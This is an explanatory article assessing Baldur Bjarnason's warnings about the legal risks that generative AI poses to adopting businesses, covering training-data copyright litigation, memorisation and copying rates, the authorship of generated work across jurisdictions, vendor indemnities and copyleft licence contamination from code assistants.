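# Baldur Bjarnason on the legal risks of generative AI: copyright, privacy and training data

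## Bjarnason's book and his case that legal risk reaches the customer

Baldur Bjarnason is an Icelandic web developer and writer. His self-published book *The Intelligence Illusion* (2023) covers what can go wrong when a business uses generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request. Most of the public dispute over generative AI and the law concerns the companies that build it, but Bjarnason writes for their customers. He argues that an adopter (a firm that uses or builds on a model someone else made) can inherit legal trouble from the vendor (the company that trained the model and sells access to it).

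Bjarnason came to the subject from publishing. In *Interview with Baldur Bjarnason on writing, AI and media* he describes studying interactive media in the UK, learning to code because nobody around him would, and becoming a specialist in the ePub format for ebooks. He earned a PhD some twenty years ago and has no formal education in computer science. He once worked at Unbound, a London publisher that crowdfunded its books, and has since lived mostly from freelance development and consulting. He is not a lawyer. The summary cards on copyright and plagiarism that accompany his book say they are not legal advice, and he tells readers to trust a real lawyer over "some guy on the internet". The disclaimer is fair. He read hundreds of papers on how the models behave and is a well-prepared amateur on that subject, but he was guessing about how a court would rule, as were most people in 2023.

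### Two editions and a deck of cards

The first edition appeared on 28 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT, with the subtitle "A practical guide to the business risks of Generative AI". Bjarnason kept its tone deliberately flat. In *The Intelligence Illusion: stepping into a pile of 'AI'*, from January 2024, he recalled an editor who kept striking out any claim he could not back with a reference, and said he had made a point of including the uses that did work. Two weeks after publication he added a deck of fifteen information cards for buyers, and later that May he put the deck online for free as *Generative AI: What You Need To Know*. The cards summarize the book's argument in a few sentences per risk, and they are where most people can read his legal views.

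The second edition of *The Intelligence Illusion* went on sale in late November 2024. At 42,000 words, it is 40 per cent longer than the first, and it has a blunter subtitle, "Why generative models are bad for business". In both editions, the first chapter on risks is "Are they breaking laws or regulations?" Bjarnason gave copyright two chapters in the 2023 edition, "Copyright protections are diminished", on the weak protection for generated work, and "Stochastic plagiarism", on models that copy. The second edition's contents page lists a single chapter in their place, "Generative model copyright issues".

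### How a model comes to hold its training data

Most of the legal argument rests on one technical fact, so it is worth going through slowly. A generative model begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with random values. Training replaces these with useful ones. For a language model the procedure is a guessing game on existing text, the training data. The software takes a passage, computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and compares the result with the token that really does. It then nudges each parameter in the direction that would have made the real token more likely, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. In symbols, training tries to make this quantity small:

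$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. Diffusion image generators learn a different task. The software adds random noise to pictures, and the model learns to remove it.

The formula rewards a model for predicting its training text, and the most reliable way to predict a passage is to memorise it, though neither procedure stores documents as a database does. When the same passage appears many times in the data, as with a famous poem or a standard software licence, training keeps pushing the probability of each next token towards 1, which makes word-for-word copying much more likely. Given the opening of a passage, a model that assigns every correct token a probability of 0.99 has about a 37 per cent chance of reproducing the next hundred tokens exactly, compared with about one in $10^{30}$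 at a probability of 0.5.

This is memorisation, in which a model stores parts of its training data closely enough to reproduce them. Bjarnason's plagiarism card pairs the word with "overfitting", which he uses for the verbatim output itself. Researchers normally use "overfitting" to mean that a model does well on its training data and badly on anything new, and a model can memorise particular passages without overfitting in that sense. The slip doesn't affect his argument that all language and diffusion models memorise, that larger ones do it more, and that it happens often enough to matter to a team using such a tool every day.

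A generative AI tool may give an adopter someone else's work with no sign that it has done so. If that work should never have been in the training data, the vendor cannot remove it just by deleting a file, because the work's influence is spread across the model's parameters.

### From unsettled law to the test case

In 2023 Bjarnason called language and diffusion models "lawsuit magnets" and wrote that their legal status in most major jurisdictions would depend on pending cases and regulatory action. He argues that customers cannot simply choose a lawful tool, because they cannot tell which tools are lawful. Vendors of the large models do not document their training data, so customers cannot see what data was used or on what terms, and therefore cannot estimate their own liability.

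In *Why I wrote The Intelligence Illusion*, Bjarnason also says that buyers cannot rely on sellers' statements about what the systems are good for. He applies the same distrust to legality in the chapter list of *The Intelligence Illusion*, where he summarizes the law chapter in one line: with so much money at stake, "you should only trust what you can verify."

Bjarnason extends the legal risk from the vendor to the customer by arguing that copyright infringement is "a matter of outcomes not process". In his view, if a firm publishes and profits from a copy, it does not matter whether an AI or a chimpanzee produced it. By this argument, a business that adopts generative AI is responsible for whatever it publishes, even though the tool's legality is unknown and courts have yet to rule in this area. He therefore warns in the chapter list that a business does not want to become "the legal test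 case" for how some law applies to AI.

Some steps in Bjarnason's argument are stronger than others. The law was indisputably unsettled in 2023. His claim about undocumented training data was broadly right at the time, but it now needs some qualification because the EU's AI Act requires vendors of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Adopters still cannot tell from a summary whether a given work was included, or under what licence.

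The last step is the weakest. An adopter becomes the test case only if someone chooses to sue it, and the lawsuits Bjarnason points to on the cards are against AI companies. This is to be expected, since the vendor did the copying on a vast scale and has the money. His argument shows that a customer could be sued and would be badly placed to defend itself, but it gives little reason to think this likely. A vendor may also have promised an indemnity, which means it would pay the customer's legal costs and damages under stated conditions. The customer's protection then depends on how good those conditions are.

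### Three ways the trouble can arrive

Bjarnason arranges his warnings by topic, such as copyright, privacy, plagiarism and code. Sorting them by how the risks would reach a firm is also useful, because a precaution that works against one kind of exposure can be worthless against another. His warnings cover three routes to the firm.

A firm that uses generative AI may itself break the law, or be accused of it, most obviously by publishing a passage the model has memorised. The cards also list risks unrelated to copyright. An organisation that hosts a model might be liable for extremist or pornographic output, since Bjarnason thought it unclear whether Section 230, the US rule that shields websites from liability for what their users post, would cover text a model generates. A firm that automates hiring or lending decisions with a biased model might break discrimination law.

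**Loss of the tool.** The adopter has done nothing wrong, but a court or regulator acts against the vendor, which must then withdraw the model or change how it behaves. Bjarnason notes on the privacy card that the US Federal Trade Commission has in the past made companies delete models they had trained on unauthorised personal data. For a customer with that model built into its product, the effect is the same as the vendor going bankrupt. *The Elegiac Hindsight of Intelligent Machines*, an essay he cut from a chapter of the first edition, compares work that depends on centrally hosted software to a town with only one road in. He was thinking of outages and heatwaves, but a court order would also cut off access. In the interview he applies similar reasoning to the manager he calls a "sceptical believer", who adopts AI in only part of the business and supposes that this limits the risk. He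 says this manager has made the firm depend on something whose problems nobody there has the expertise to spot.

Even if nobody sues, a firm can find that it does not own what the tool made and that a competitor may copy it. Bjarnason advises treating generated images and text as non-exclusive, like pictures from a stock library.

An indemnity covers only part of this risk. It may pay for a lawsuit against the adopter, but it will not keep a withdrawn model running and cannot create a copyright where the law gives none. Keeping a second vendor's model ready helps if the first becomes unavailable, but does nothing about a copied paragraph the firm has already published.

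### His advice, and how it hardened

The first edition contained four recommendations about how to use the technology, each a chapter title. The second edition keeps three of them in a harsher form.

| Question | First edition (2023) | Second edition (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools? | "Only use specialised Generative AI tools that you've vetted" | "Avoid large and general-purpose generative models" |
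| How open? | "Prefer transparent and open generative AI" | No corresponding chapter |
| Who should use them? | "Prefer internal tools over externally-facing chatbots" | "Do not give customers direct access to a generative model" |
| For what work? | "Use it primarily for derivation, conversion, and modification" | "If you have to, use generative models mostly to modify" |

The 2023 list follows from the argument about verification. A firm can investigate a small model before buying it if the model was built for one task on data its makers have described. Keeping the tool inside the company prevents outsiders from prompting it to produce unlawful output, which Bjarnason considers nearly impossible to prevent once the public has access. Using a model to modify existing work helps with ownership, because he thinks the result is likely to keep its copyright protection if a person wrote the original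 and the model only converts it.

These precautions are sensible but leave gaps. Limiting use to internal work doesn't protect a firm if its vendor has to withdraw the model, and converting a text is safe only if the firm already had the right to use that text.

The missing row, on transparent, open models, matters most because these models were Bjarnason's answer to the problem that customers cannot verify what they cannot see. In the essay cut from the first edition, he could still imagine a big technology company building a tested model into its operating system, one "ethically trained on documented data sets". By the time of the interview, he had given up on this. He said that so-called open-source models are not really open, because nobody can rebuild them from what their makers publish, the training process is usually undocumented, and the licences often restrict commercial use in ways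 that make any business use risky. If he is right, an adopter who follows the 2023 advice to vet a tool will usually find too little information to do so. The remaining option is to avoid the tools, which is roughly the second edition's conclusion. However, his judgement of open models is sweeping given how much they vary, and a firm can at least read a licence before relying on it.

Bjarnason explained the change of tone on Mastodon, where he wrote as "baldur", when the second edition came out. He said the risks had not changed since he began work on the first edition, but technology companies now cared less about the harm their products did, and what little optimism he had about the future of the models had proved "completely unwarranted". He now wanted to make clear that he did not think the models could ever be good for business.

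Bjarnason returned to the question in *Have I hardened against LLMs?* (2026), a reply to a reader who had asked him that. *All Writing*, his site's feed, dates the post to 9 February, though a syndicated copy is dated 28 May. He says his view of the technology is roughly the same as when the first edition appeared: it is narrowly useful, and its drawbacks far outweigh its benefits. But his opinion of the industry, managers and his fellow web developers has hardened. He compares himself to someone who writes a sober report on lead paint, mentions among pages of harms that it might save a few per cent in production, and then watches readers seize on the saving.

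The law is one item in a long list in that post. Bjarnason writes that vendors have persistently and deliberately ignored it, and that some of the resulting lawsuits "might have liability implications for many end users". His example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and sexual abuse material. This is a stronger accusation than he made in 2023, when he argued that a customer could not tell whether a vendor had complied with the law.

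His unchanged view of the technology is harder to defend. He wrote on the cards that AI models cannot handle truly new problems, and that is no longer true of the models of 2026. His legal argument doesn't depend on that claim, though. A model that writes better prose or code can still have memorised someone else's, and a firm that finds its tools more useful will use them more and have more to lose if one is withdrawn.

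In an essay of 14 May 2026, Bjarnason gave a political explanation for why vendors had not yet faced more serious legal consequences. "AI", he wrote, depends on political clout, which lets companies infringe copyright and violate software licences and makes them "at least temporarily immune" to other kinds of claim. He also thinks the American power behind this clout is failing. If he is right on both points, adopters who are reassured by how little has happened to vendors so far are relying on the vendors' political protection, which may not extend to customers.

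## Copyright claims over training data and copied output

Copyright law treats training and output as separate acts. A ruling against training would affect an adopter only through its vendor, but an adopter that uses copied output can itself infringe copyright. Bjarnason warned about both, but on training he mostly relied on other people's legal arguments.

### The case against training

Bjarnason's early comments on the lawsuits are a sentence or two long, in notes that borrow the titles of the articles they link to. In *Some Thoughts on Five Pending AI Litigations*, from March 2023, he agreed with the article's prediction that lawsuits in the EU would follow the American ones. In *Copyright lawsuits pose a serious threat to generative AI*, from April, he wrote that lawsuits, EU regulators and unsolved technical problems made generative AI's dominance less certain than people claimed. By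 February 2024 he sounded impatient, writing in *The AI community needs to take copyright lawsuits seriously* that people might listen now that a law professor was making the argument, since they had ignored him when he made it.

Later that year he found a fuller legal argument in a paper by Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office. He quoted it at length and approvingly in *An interesting analysis of fair use and generative models*, and called its conclusion "quite damning".

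Charlesworth's subject is fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors together:

1. the purpose of the use, and especially whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original
2. the nature of the copied work, since novels get stronger protection than manuals
3. how much of the work the defendant took
4. the effect on the market for the work

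Charlesworth thinks all four fair use factors count against AI companies. She argues that training builds the text itself into the model, token by token, to capture its expression, while the companies say that a model learns statistical facts about a text and then no longer needs it. Courts have excused copying for search engines and indexes because those used the works for a function. She argues that a generative model instead exploits the expression for its own sake and can produce competitors to the originals. She also doesn't think that turning a work into tokens transforms it. She sees this as the same kind of reformatting as converting customers' CDs into files for streaming, which a court held was not fair use.

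The companies also say they could not possibly license everything they need, but Charlesworth points to the licences they have already signed. Their remaining argument is that society needs these models and building them requires mass copying. Bjarnason replies that "a policy argument is not a legal defence when you're being sued".

Her account of the technology fits passages that a model has memorised, but it fits less well for a page that the model was trained on once and cannot reproduce. Her argument requires the account to hold for every work.

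In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, the law professor Matthew Sag (2026) starts from nearly the same precedents and reaches the opposite result. Courts have allowed search engines, plagiarism detectors and reverse engineers to copy whole works as an intermediate step, because the public did not ordinarily receive the copied expression. Sag calls this non-expressive use and thinks training belongs in the same category. He says licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does in music, but not for billions, and that the deals in the news cover a tiny fraction of what a leading model needs. Both scholars accept that functional copying can be fair, but they disagree about whether a language model is a functional use, which depends partly on how often it reproduces the copied expression.

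### What the American courts have done with it

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled within days of each other on whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. Wolters Kluwer's *Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe?* compares the decisions. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a central library was not. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta. Both judges found the purpose of training highly transformative and thought it reasonable to copy entire books for that purpose.

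Charlesworth's argument about encoding did not help the authors. The law firm Clifford Chance notes in *AI and copyright* that Alsup assumed the trained model held a compressed copy of every book and still found the training fair, partly because filters kept the copies from users. Her licensing argument failed too. Both judges said that authors have no right to control a market in training licences, so losing fees from one does not count as harm.

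Chhabria did offer authors another argument, called market dilution. A model trained on romance novels could flood the market with new ones, and he thought evidence of this could win authors the fourth fair use factor even if none of the new books copied anything. The authors before him had presented no such evidence. Alsup compared this argument to objecting that schools teach children to write. Chhabria called the comparison inapt because one person with a model can produce countless competing works. The theory has no precedent, but it is the copyright owners' best hope against a model that never repeats its training data.

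Anthropic then settled over the piracy. US law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 per work without proof of actual loss. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that the case covered 482,460 books, so the maximum came to about $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and that authors will receive about $3,000 per book. Anthropic must destroy the pirated libraries, but its customers can still use Claude. The settlement releases only claims over past conduct and does not cover claims about Claude's output.

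That outcome is much milder for adopters than the withdrawal Bjarnason feared. Chhabria also suggested that courts might prefer to make vendors pay copyright owners rather than forbid training. If so, vendors would probably pass the cost on to their customers.

The first appeals ruling went the other way, in a rather different case. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up whose contractors had used thousands of Westlaw headnotes (short summaries of points of law) to write training material for a legal search engine. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used Westlaw's material for a very similar purpose. Ross's software generated no text and only returned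 passages from court opinions.

*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) treats the ruling as a warning to the big vendors. Kevin Madigan wrote it for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* stresses that the court was careful to say this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately.

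The ruling matters most to adopters that do some of their own training. A firm that fine-tunes a model on a rival's manuals to build a competing product looks more like Ross than like Anthropic, and Ross did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for its contractors' copying. Ross is also the closest so far to Bjarnason's "legal test case". Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters sued in 2020 and that Ross shut its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the litigation. The appeal ruling came five years after the shutdown, too late to save the product even if Ross had won.

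### The government's statement and the pending cases

The US Department of Justice sided with the vendors on 1 September 2026, when it filed a statement of interest, the government's version of a friend-of-the-court brief, in the combined copyright suits against OpenAI in New York. Sag reports that the department called training highly transformative, rejected market dilution as a relevant harm, and asked the court to judge training separately from any infringing output. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) notes that the department also argued that compulsory paid licensing would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage. The New York Times, one of the plaintiffs, accused the administration of siding with "trillion-dollar AI companies", according to *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (Associated Press, 2026). *Scoop*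 (Fischer and Flynn, 2026) reported that the filing surprised key agencies within the government.

The judge is free to ignore the statement. Bjarnason was too quick to dismiss the kind of policy argument that makes up much of it. Fair use is a balancing test, and judges have often considered what the public gains from a new technology. But the statement offers adopters little protection. If courts separate training from output, as the department wants, a vendor can win a case over training while its customers can still be sued over what they publish.

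The next ruling on generative AI may come from a suit over song lyrics. In March 2026, music publishers asked a California judge to find that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training Claude and in Claude's output (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). At an October hearing, the judge seemed open to the fair use defence (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*), but at a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). A federal judge has also dismissed claims over more than 20,000 other songs, though the publishers can amend their complaint (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). As of 5 November, the courts had still not settled whether AI firms may train on copyrighted work (Williams, *Where US Courts Stand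 on AI Training*, 2026).

### Britain and Germany

European law relies on narrower exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, rather than a general fair use defence. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the British exception covers only non-commercial research, while the EU also lets companies mine works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out. In Like Company v Google, the EU's Court of Justice is now considering whether the EU exception covers generative AI at all.

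The main British and German decisions disagree about what a model contains. In Getty Images v Stability AI, from November 2025, the English High Court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store the pictures it was trained on, so the model was not an infringing copy. The court did not rule on the training itself. In GEMA v OpenAI, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models stored song lyrics because they could reproduce them almost word for word. It held that the data mining exception did not cover memorisation. According to Clifford Chance, the court compared the model to lossy compression, which is close to Charlesworth's view.

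Following Bjarnason's early advice to use open models and internal tools could create a copyright risk if the Munich reasoning survives appeal. Under that reasoning, a firm that downloads an open model to its own servers may be copying protected works contained in the model. The firm would not make that copy if it only sent prompts to a vendor's service.

### Stochastic plagiarism

Bjarnason called the second danger "stochastic plagiarism" in the 2023 book. In the public summary of *Stochastic plagiarism*, on his newsletter site Out of the Software Crisis, he applies his rule about outcomes rather than process to text that a model reproduces at random, and adds that a partial copy can infringe. Plagiarism breaks academic and professional rules, but the legal claim is copyright infringement. Bjarnason is right that a business can be liable for infringement even if it publishes a copy unknowingly.

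But how the output was produced matters more than he allows. Infringement requires copying, so two writers who independently produce the same sentence do not infringe each other's rights. An adopter will find this defence hard to use, because the tool has had access to every work in its training data. The owner still has to connect the output to their particular work, and Clifford Chance points out that this can be very difficult when the training data contains billions of items.

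In *Plagiarism*, the card on this subject, Bjarnason puts the rate of verbatim copying at around 0.1–1 per cent, depending on whether the vendor tries to reduce it. He gives one range for GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, the image generator Stable Diffusion and many language models. The sources in his reference list measured different things:

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
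| GitHub's Copilot page | Code suggestions containing a match of more than about 150 characters | About 1% |
| Lee and colleagues, on language models | Tokens in unprompted output that belong to a copied run of 50 tokens | Over 1%, or about 0.1% after removing duplicates from the training data |
| Somepalli and colleagues, on Stable Diffusion | Generated images with strong similarity to a training image | About 1.9% |

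The range appears to be Lee's, applied to the other tools as well. Only GitHub's figure is a rate per suggestion, which is the number a user would want. Somepalli's figure is outside the range and measures close resemblance rather than verbatim copying.

Newer studies make a single copying rate look even less useful. Aerni and colleagues (2025) gave popular chatbots ordinary tasks, such as writing a letter, and found that up to 15 per cent of the text overlapped with snippets from the internet. The snippets could be as short as 50 characters, and many were stock phrases. Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, though the models they tested had not memorised most books. In Kadrey, by contrast, Meta's expert could not get Llama to reproduce more than 50 tokens from any of the plaintiffs' books. These results are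 compatible because memorisation is concentrated in famous and much-copied works. The risk therefore depends heavily on what a user asks for.

Still, Bjarnason's figure shows how a small rate adds up. If each output has a probability $p$ of containing a match, and the outputs are independent, the chance of at least one match in $n$ outputs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a team that produces 200 outputs, the chance of at least one copied output is about 18 per cent if the copying rate is 0.1 per cent, and 87 per cent if it is 1 per cent. Bjarnason is right that such copying rates are high for daily use. These figures assume that outputs are independent, but in practice a team that keeps asking for similar material will tend to get its matches in clusters.

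A match is not necessarily an infringement. The copied text may be out of copyright, or too short or ordinary to protect. The firm may have a licence, the use may be fair, or the output may go unpublished. If, for illustration, one match in fifty were a protected passage that the firm published without a defence, the 87 per cent would fall to about 4 per cent. The real proportion matters more to a business than the rate on the card, but nobody has measured it.

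Bjarnason also writes on the card that "paraphrased text is still infringement", which is too broad. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the facts or ideas, so anyone may report a newspaper's findings in new words. A paraphrase can infringe when it follows the original closely enough, scene by scene or sentence by sentence. Bjarnason is more careful about photographs, where he says that restaging one "can be" infringement. In the case he cites, Mannion v. Coors, a beer advertisement imitated a portrait of a basketball player, and the judge left the question of similarity for a jury.

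Clifford Chance considers recognisable fictional characters the riskiest output. Users often ask for these characters by name. A picture of a famous cartoon character can infringe even if nobody can trace it to a particular training image, because the character itself may be a protected work.

### When the customer is the defendant

Vendors have an interest in blaming the user. In April 2026 Anthropic argued in the lyrics case that its users, not the company, cause any output of lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). A month earlier, the US Supreme Court had strengthened the vendors' position by holding in Cox v. Sony that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it actively encourages infringement or tailors its service to it. Film studios suing the image company Midjourney argue that the ruling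 still allows claims of intentional promotion, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. Contrary to Anthropic's argument, the Munich court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics because simple prompts had been enough to produce them.

If the vendors' argument succeeds, copyright owners will have more reason to sue customers. Suits against users are still rare compared with those against vendors. In one, filed in 2024, Alcon Entertainment alleges that it refused Tesla permission to use its film *Blade Runner 2049* at the launch of Tesla's robotaxi, and that Tesla then used an AI-generated imitation of a scene from it. Alcon is alleging deliberate imitation, which a firm can choose to avoid. Bjarnason warns about accidental copying, and Alcon's suit is not evidence that owners are suing over that.

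In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI products and to pay any judgment or settlement, provided they kept the built-in filters on and did not set out to infringe. OpenAI made a similar promise to its enterprise and developer customers two months later. It did not cover consumer accounts, so an employee who pastes work from a personal account into a company report may leave the firm without indemnity.

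OpenAI's business terms have excluded from its indemnity customers who should have known that the output was likely to infringe, who lacked the rights to what they put in, or who modified the output or combined it with other products. The last exclusion is troublesome because a careful firm edits generated text before publishing it. This editing may give OpenAI a reason not to pay, even though it may also be what gives the firm a copyright in the result.

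## Who owns generated work, and which licence covers generated code

A firm that publishes generated text unedited may have no copyright in it. On the card titled *Copyright*, Bjarnason writes that every major legal jurisdiction requires human authorship "to some extent", and that copyright is very unlikely to protect art or text generated from a prompt. Without that protection, the firm could not stop others from copying the work and making money from it.

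According to the card, copyright usually protects a larger work that a person wrote, even if it includes generated material. If a person arranges generated pieces in a specific way, copyright protects the arrangement but not the pieces.

Bjarnason's comparison with stock pictures makes generated work look better protected than it is. Two firms can license the same stock photograph, and its owner can sue a third firm that uses it without a licence. Nobody can sue over the copying of a generated picture that has no copyright, so a rival can take it from the firm's website for free. This matters little for a blog illustration but a great deal for a game's characters or a textbook, where the exclusive right is most of what the firm has to sell.

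### The human authorship requirement in the United States

Copyright protects only what a person created, a rule known as the human authorship requirement. The U.S. Copyright Office applied this rule to generative AI in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025). The Office concluded that copyright does not cover purely generated material, and that with current tools a prompt alone gives the user too little control over the result to count as its author.

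The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes the US Copyright Office's main example, a prompt for a bespectacled cat in a robe reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture matched the prompt, but the cat's breed, pose and facial expression came from the software, as did an incongruous human hand. The Office doesn't think revising the prompt strengthens a claim to copyright. It calls this "re-rolling the dice", and effort alone doesn't qualify a work for American copyright. The Office left open a different answer for future tools that let a prompt closely control the work's expression.

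The courts have backed the basic rule. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture that his system, the "Creativity Machine", had made on its own (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Copyright Office refused, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) points out that the appeals ruling stands but the Supreme Court has not addressed the question.

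Thaler's case was easy because he named a machine as the author, so it gives little help to a designer who spent two days prompting, selecting and retouching. Her best guide is the Copyright Office's report, which says officials must judge human contributions case by case, though a court could disagree with it.

A US Copyright Office decision supports Bjarnason's point about arrangements. The Office cancelled part of its registration of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova, after learning that the image generator Midjourney had produced the pictures. Kashtanova kept the copyright in the text and in the selection and arrangement of the images, so someone else could reuse a single picture but not reprint the book.

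### Output made from a human work

The card's claim about derived output is doubtful. Bjarnason says that when an AI generates something from a human-authored work, the result is a derivative work of the original and "is likely to be protected". A derivative work is a new work based on an older one, such as a translation or the film of a novel. If the output is derivative, the owner of the original may have a claim over it, but that does not give anyone a copyright in what the machine added.

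For another picture, *Rose Enigma*, Kashtanova drew a mask and roses by hand and gave the drawing to an image generator with a text prompt. According to the Copyright Alliance, the Office registered the result because the drawing was "clearly perceptible" in it, including the outline of the mask and the placement of four leaves. But the registration excludes the background lighting and the realistic depth of the nose, lips and rosebuds, which Kashtanova had to disclaim because the software had supplied them.

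Suppose a firm uses a model to translate its own product manual into French. A competitor who copies the French text also copies the order, examples and explanations that the firm's writers chose, so the firm can sue over those. If the model reduces the manual to ten bare facts, almost none of the writers' expression remains. And if someone else owns the manual, the firm may have made an infringing copy. Bjarnason's claim holds for close conversions of a firm's own material, the use he recommends, but it is weaker when the output follows the original less closely.

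### Europe, and the exceptions

In a note from January 2023, *Qualification of AI creations as “works” under EU copyright law*, Bjarnason wrote that the answer on copyright protection for generated work seemed to be "no" in the US but that EU law was less clear. The note was more careful than the card, and it is still right. The EU has no specific rule on generated work. Its Court of Justice asks whether a work is the author's "own intellectual creation", meaning that it shows a person's free and creative choices.

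The Free Software Foundation Europe, which promotes software that anyone may use, study, share and change, reviewed the case law in August 2026 in *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code*. A Prague court held in 2023 that writing a prompt does not generally make someone an author. More recently, the Munich District Court rejected a copyright claim over three logos that a person had made with a language model. The Munich judges did accept that repeated prompting might in some cases produce an output that reflects the user's personality, which the U.S. Copyright Office does not accept. Erickson, in *Copyright protection in AI-generated works*, goes further, arguing that directing a system with text prompts would seem to leave enough creative room for protection under the EU test. European firms therefore know that they need significant human input, but not how much. CADE's *Copyright and artificial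 intelligence*, which summarises a European Parliament briefing, also finds no clear threshold.

The card's statement about "every major legal jurisdiction" is too broad, mainly because of the UK. Under section 9(3) of its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation. On its face, that could give a firm the copyright in whatever its staff generate. But Blaszczyk (2023), in *Contradictions of Computer-Generated Works’ Protection*, argues that the Act contradicts itself because it also requires originality, which he thinks a work without an author cannot have. He found only one case that cited the rule. As of August 2026 the rule was still in force and, as the FSFE notes, no court had tested it on the output of a language model. Irish law has nearly the same wording.

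A Chinese ruling contradicts a different part of the card. In Li v. Liu, the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a man after a blogger used his AI-generated picture of a woman without permission. Erickson explains that the court counted the man's prompts, such as "cool pose" and "film grain", toward authorship, along with his settings and his choice among the results. The court still required a human author, but it accepted a person who had mostly written prompts, an outcome Bjarnason considered very unlikely. Other Chinese courts have turned down similar claims. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that India's Copyright Office takes the position stated in that title. Ukraine has created a separate, limited right for computer-generated output, which a program's lawful users can hold.

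A firm that sells in several countries could therefore own a generated picture in one country and have no rights to it in another. Bjarnason's advice to assume the firm has no exclusive rights is still the safe rule for anything it publishes worldwide.

### What a copyleft licence requires

With generated code, a firm also has to consider the licence on any code the model copied. Open-source licences let anyone use a program's source code on certain conditions. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, require little more than keeping the author's copyright notice and the licence text. A copyleft licence also requires anyone who distributes a derivative work to license it on the same terms and supply the source. The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL).

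The GPL requires people to share source code only when they distribute the software. A firm may change GPL code and run it on its own machines without publishing anything. If it sells customers a program that includes the code, it must offer them the source of the whole derivative program under the GPL. One variant, the AGPL, extends this duty to modified software that people use over a network. Another, the LGPL, lets a proprietary program use a library as long as the library itself stays under the LGPL.

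Licence contamination happens when copyleft code enters a project whose own licence is incompatible with it. Bjarnason warns of this on the card *Code Generation* and in the one relevant chapter he published in full, *AI code copilots are backwards-facing tools in a novelty-seeking industry*. His argument about GitHub's assistant Copilot has four steps:

1. GitHub and OpenAI trained the model behind Copilot on public code, including code under the GPL.
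2. The model sometimes reproduces that code, without the licence.
3. GitHub's filter holds back suggestions that closely match public code.
4. If Copilot alters the copied code "in even the slightest way", the filter misses it, but the firm's code is still contaminated.

The first two steps are sound, although only a small share of suggestions are copies. The fourth is partly right. Renaming the variables in a function can hide a copy from a program that compares text, without making the code original. But "the slightest way" probably overstates how easily a copy can get past a filter that also looks for near matches. Moreover, an altered copy infringes only if it takes expression that copyright protects. Code is functional, and judges disregard the parts that any competent programmer would have written the same way. The worrying case is a long, distinctive function that the model has changed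 enough to pass the filter but not enough to make it new.

Suppose a firm sells a proprietary payroll program of 100,000 lines, and one of its programmers accepts an 80-line function from Copilot for calculating overtime. Copilot has reproduced the function from a GPL project with new variable names, and the filter does not block it. While the firm runs the program only on its own servers, it does not have to release its source code. Once it ships a version that customers install, it is distributing a work derived from GPL code without meeting the licence's conditions, which infringes the author's copyright. As with copied text, ignorance is no defence. The FSFE notes that liability usually falls on whoever distributes the code, here the firm and not GitHub.

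The GPL does not automatically extend to all 100,000 lines, though the word "contamination" suggests it does. The firm can publish its source, buy a separate licence from the author, or replace the 80 lines. Replacing them is usually cheapest, but the firm has to find the function first and may still owe damages for copies it has already sold. Customers receive compiled software, so the author may never see the copied lines. A prospective buyer of the company is more likely to find them when scanning its code.

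### Training only on permissive code

Bjarnason proposes training coding models only on permissively licensed code. He says this would make memorisation and overfitting "non-issues" and reduce antagonism with open-source programmers. He was concerned that GitHub had included copyleft code at all, and thought this hinted at a lack of internal criticism.

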